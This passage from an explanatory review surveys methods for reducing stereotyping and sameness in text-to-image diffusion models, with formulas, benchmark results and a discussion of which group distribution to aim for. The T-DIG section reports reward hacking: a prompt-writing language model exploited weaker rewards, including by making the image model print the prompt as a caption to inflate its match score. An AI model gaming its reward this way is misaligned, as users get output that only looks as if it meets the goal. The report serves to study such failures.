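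Those scores pool all the occupations, so opposite skews can cancel out. All five categories appeared in only 19% of 16-picture sets, up from 9%. A perfectly balanced model would include all five in 86% of sets. Like other tuning by trial and error, MultiMaxPO can't bring back a type that the model never draws.

### Editing what a word does

Other methods change how the denoiser responds to particular words. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) edits the cross-attention weights, which control how each word influences the picture. This balanced gender for most of 36 professions in Stable Diffusion. But editing one profession affected others, so the method adds each finished profession to a list of words that later edits must not change.

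*MIST* (2024) points out that earlier methods of this kind needed a list of 225 professions to protect, which is hard to write by hand. MIST edits only the model's response to the marker at the end of the prompt, and it can adjust gender, race and eyeglasses together. The goal of an edit is less clear for a word like "Mexican", because replacing every sombrero with a baseball cap would remove the sombreros but leave the people just as uniform.

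In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) adjust the prompt's encoding while the picture forms, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their program repeatedly uses CLIP to compare an estimate of the final picture with a target such as "a female person", and nudges the encoding toward that target. On six professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, their measure of gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26. Early adjustments changed the whole picture and late ones mostly changed details, which fits the theory that the type shown is determined early in sampling.

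None of these tests measured how much people of the same group differ from each other.

### Training on a community's own pictures

*SCoFT* (2024) addresses group prompts more directly, using prompts that name a culture, such as a request for two people in traditional clothing. The researchers worked with communities to collect pictures that represent their cultures, then trained Stable Diffusion further on them. They also used a second technique that pushed the model away from its earlier misrepresentations. In a study of 51 people from five countries, participants found the generated images more relevant to their culture and less stereotyped than the original model's. Training on the community pictures helped on its own, and adding the second technique helped further.

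This is fairly good evidence that training data controls some of the stereotyping, because the new pictures changed the result while the kind of model stayed the same. But pictures can be free of stereotypes and still look alike, and a small collection could even narrow the range of what the model draws. *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) also notes that this approach is hard to extend to underrepresented cultures, because so little training data exists for them.

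### Pushing a batch of images apart

Some methods make the pictures in a batch differ from each other without changing the trained model. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published one such method, DetNO, which changes only the starting noise.

The program first draws random noise for each picture and asks the denoiser for a one-step guess of the finished image. These guesses are blurry, but they already show the layout and main colors. The program then calculates the similarity of every pair,

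S_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ²)

where d_ij is the distance between guesses i and j, and σ is a typical distance. It adjusts the noise to reduce

−log det(S) + λ·Σᵢ (distance moved by guess i)²

and then generates the pictures in the usual way. For two pictures with similarity s, the determinant det(S) is 1 − s². That is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 for a similarity of 0.5, so reducing the first term pushes the pictures apart. In larger batches, the determinant also gets close to zero when one picture is nearly a blend of several others, even if no two are near-duplicates. The second term stops the noise from moving too far. Without it, some pictures looked like cartoons or had corrupted colors.

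Lee and colleagues tested DetNO on 2,000 captions of everyday photographs. The Vendi score rose from 4.74 to 4.80 for sets of five pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2.86 to 2.89 for sets of three from SDXL, and from 4.25 to 4.40 for sets of five from Stable Diffusion 3. The gains are small partly because the scores started near their maximum, which is the number of pictures in the set. DetNO closed about a fifth to a quarter of the gap to that maximum. On Stable Diffusion 3, predicted human preference fell slightly, from 22.57 to 22.50 on one measure and from 1.05 to 1.01 on another.

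Some of the new variety was useful for training a classifier to recognize 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The classifier learned from one real photograph per breed plus 16 generated ones, and its accuracy was 52.2% with ordinary generated pictures and 54.2% with DetNO's.

Because the denoiser and the guidance scale stayed the same, the model must already have been able to draw the extra pictures. At least some of the sameness therefore comes from where ordinary starting noise leads rather than from missing knowledge. Guidance schedules, which change the strength of guidance during sampling, also recovered some variety without retraining. But Lee and colleagues did not separately test group prompts, and DetNO's formula does not set how common a feature should be. For two pictures from the imaginary country, the most varied result is one shirt and one robe, however common each is there.

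### Steering without labeled pictures

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, combine a target for group shares with a separate push for variety. "Without supervision" in the paper's title means that nobody has to label training pictures by gender or race. Someone still has to name the attribute, in sentences such as "a photo of a young person".

First, they train a small network, once for each image model, to predict the embedding of the finished picture from the denoiser's internal activity. The sentences define directions in the same embedding space, so the program can estimate early on whether a picture is heading toward a young face or an old one. It then assigns each picture in the batch to a category, in the target proportions, and tries to give each one the category it already leans toward. At each step, it changes the denoiser's guess D(x) to

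D(x) + σ²·∇[w_fair·f_fair + w_div·f_div]

Here σ is the noise level, and f_fair is higher when pictures match their assigned categories. To calculate f_div, the program adds noise to the current guess, denoises it again, and measures how much the predicted embedding changes. The embedding changes more for unusual pictures than for typical ones, so f_div favors unusual pictures.

The diversity term can add variety that the fairness term alone misses. In one example from a model of celebrity faces, the fairness term turned three of six women into men, but every face now looked straight at the camera. Adding the diversity term made one woman look older, and one man turned his head and gained a mustache. In a larger test on another face model, the Vendi score rose from 6.26 with the fairness term alone to 6.43 with both.

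The table compares results for doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first three columns of numbers measure the distance from equal shares. The last column gives FID, which compares the pictures with real photographs of faces. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 | 120.1 |
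| Fine-tuning, from 2023 | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 | 161.5 |
| Editing internal features (Shi and colleagues) | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 | 99.2 to 119.9 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 | 110.6 to 114.7 |

Fine-tuning worked well for gender and race, but it left the mix of ages almost unchanged and made the pictures less realistic, as measured by FID. The FID is the same for all three attributes, so the comparison probably used one tuned model, and its developers may not have tuned it for age.

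Debias Anything brought the share of women among generated doctors to 51%, but the share was still 71% among nurses and 77% among receptionists. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that this kind of guidance can only make the model draw more of what it already draws, and Stable Diffusion almost never draws a male nurse unless the prompt asks for one. Yet about 11% of the nurses in its training images were men, so a lack of male nurses in the data can't fully explain why it rarely draws them. The captions may have taught the model to draw male nurses only when the prompt says "male nurse", or ordinary guidance, set to w = 7.5 in this test, may have removed the few it would otherwise have drawn.

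The study reports no variety score for Stable Diffusion, and none of its text prompts named a group. It therefore can't show whether the diversity term would vary the clothing in a hundred pictures of Mexicans.

### Asking for variety in words

With *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), users say what they want to vary. Someone who sees four similar pictures might ask for different "dog breeds" or camera angles. A language model then writes four new prompts that differ in that respect, and an unchanged image model generates a picture from each.

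Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model with the reward

r = D − λ·L_match − μ·L_length − η·L_preference

D is a Vendi score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It uses a network that measures how similar two pictures are on an attribute described in words, such as "lighting". The other terms penalize prompts that are too long and pictures that match the original prompt less well or that people would probably like less.

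The language model exploited every weaker version of this reward. With D alone, a score for matching the prompt fell from 0.865 to 0.228. With an added penalty for poor matching, the model wrote prompts averaging 123 words. With a further penalty for length, it sometimes had the image model print the user's prompt as a caption inside the picture, which raised the matching score.

The table shows results with the full reward on 405 requests from people who used the system.

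| Image model | Variety along the requested axis, ordinary sampling | With T-DIG | Change in match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.124 | 0.379 | −3.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.202 | 0.346 | −0.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.211 | 0.359 | +1.6% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 0.143 | 0.395 | −5.1% |

T-DIG raised variety 2.3-fold on average. The largest loss was in FLUX.2 klein, where one measure of predicted preference fell 10%. With T-DIG at half strength, human raters judged its pictures more varied than ordinary ones, and at least as faithful to the prompt, in 57% to 83% of comparisons.

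All four T-DIG pictures start from the same noise, so only their wording makes them differ. The ordinary pictures, which had the same wording but different noise, varied much less, so these image models can evidently draw more variety than they do by default. On Qwen-Image, with 250 everyday captions and no particular axis of variation, T-DIG raised a general variety score by up to 0.39, while changing the guidance scale raised it by at most 0.13. T-DIG's prompts add details that the original captions never asked for, so comparing these gains doesn't show how much of the variety guidance removes.

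The researchers took their test requests from real users but didn't separately test prompts that name a group. One person in an earlier study asked to vary "people's ethnicity", and the researchers warn that requests about ethnicity or gender could produce stereotyped pictures. That seems likely for prompts that name a group. If asked to vary the clothes of "a Mexican person", the language model might choose a charro suit, a poncho, an embroidered blouse and a folk dancer's dress. The four pictures would score well for variety even though each one would be a cliché. Prompt rewriters that add variety and FairPro, which writes a new system prompt for each request, also depend on what a language model has learned about the group.

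### Which distribution should a model aim for?

Most of these methods aim for equal shares, but users can set other targets. *LightFair* (2025) started from a model that drew nine male doctors for every female one, and set targets of both 7:3 and 3:7. d'Audiffret and colleagues point out that a method able to set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. They say their method enforces whatever distribution someone chooses and can't determine which one is fair.

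Equal shares make most sense for neutral prompts. Someone who asks for "a doctor" usually isn't asking for a sample of the medical workforce, and matching official statistics would repeat whatever discrimination shaped them. Equal shares also require no population data. They make little sense within a group, though. Fewer than half of Indians are over 60, so showing half of them at that age would be wrong even if the pictures looked varied.

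For group prompts, the real distribution is a better starting point because it rules out both sameness and exaggeration. But there are no official statistics on things like clothing. When the system in *Who Defines Fairness?* has no figures, it defaults to equal shares unless the user chooses something else. If someone extended it to clothing, this default would show half the people in the imaginary country wearing robes.

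Users also see only a few pictures at a time. If 80% of people wear shirts, four pictures sampled at that rate will all show shirts 41% of the time. Someone looking for ideas might reasonably prefer a wider spread, as long as they don't assume it reflects how the country dresses.

A third option is to ask members of the group what looks true to life. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures of their own cultures and found about half of those demeaning. The Swiss evaluators found every picture stereotyped but none demeaning, while the Ugandans found 60% of theirs demeaning.

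Group members can also catch errors that would raise a variety score. Some of the Swiss pictures showed people in Bavarian lederhosen, which added variety but came from the wrong country, and the group's only Swiss German rated those pictures lower. One Nigerian evaluator said that none of the breakfast pictures showed "a typical Igbo breakfast", a detail that a national average would not reflect. Choi and colleagues found that SDXL's objects seemed varied partly because 56% of its pictures broke the instructions, for example by showing several products instead of one.

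Members' judgments can't replace statistics, however. A Mexican can say whether a sombrero looks right, or whether anyone would wear one to the office, but will find it much harder to say whether 2 or 10 pictures in 100 should include one. Answering that would require counting sombreros in a representative set of photographs, which none of these studies did.
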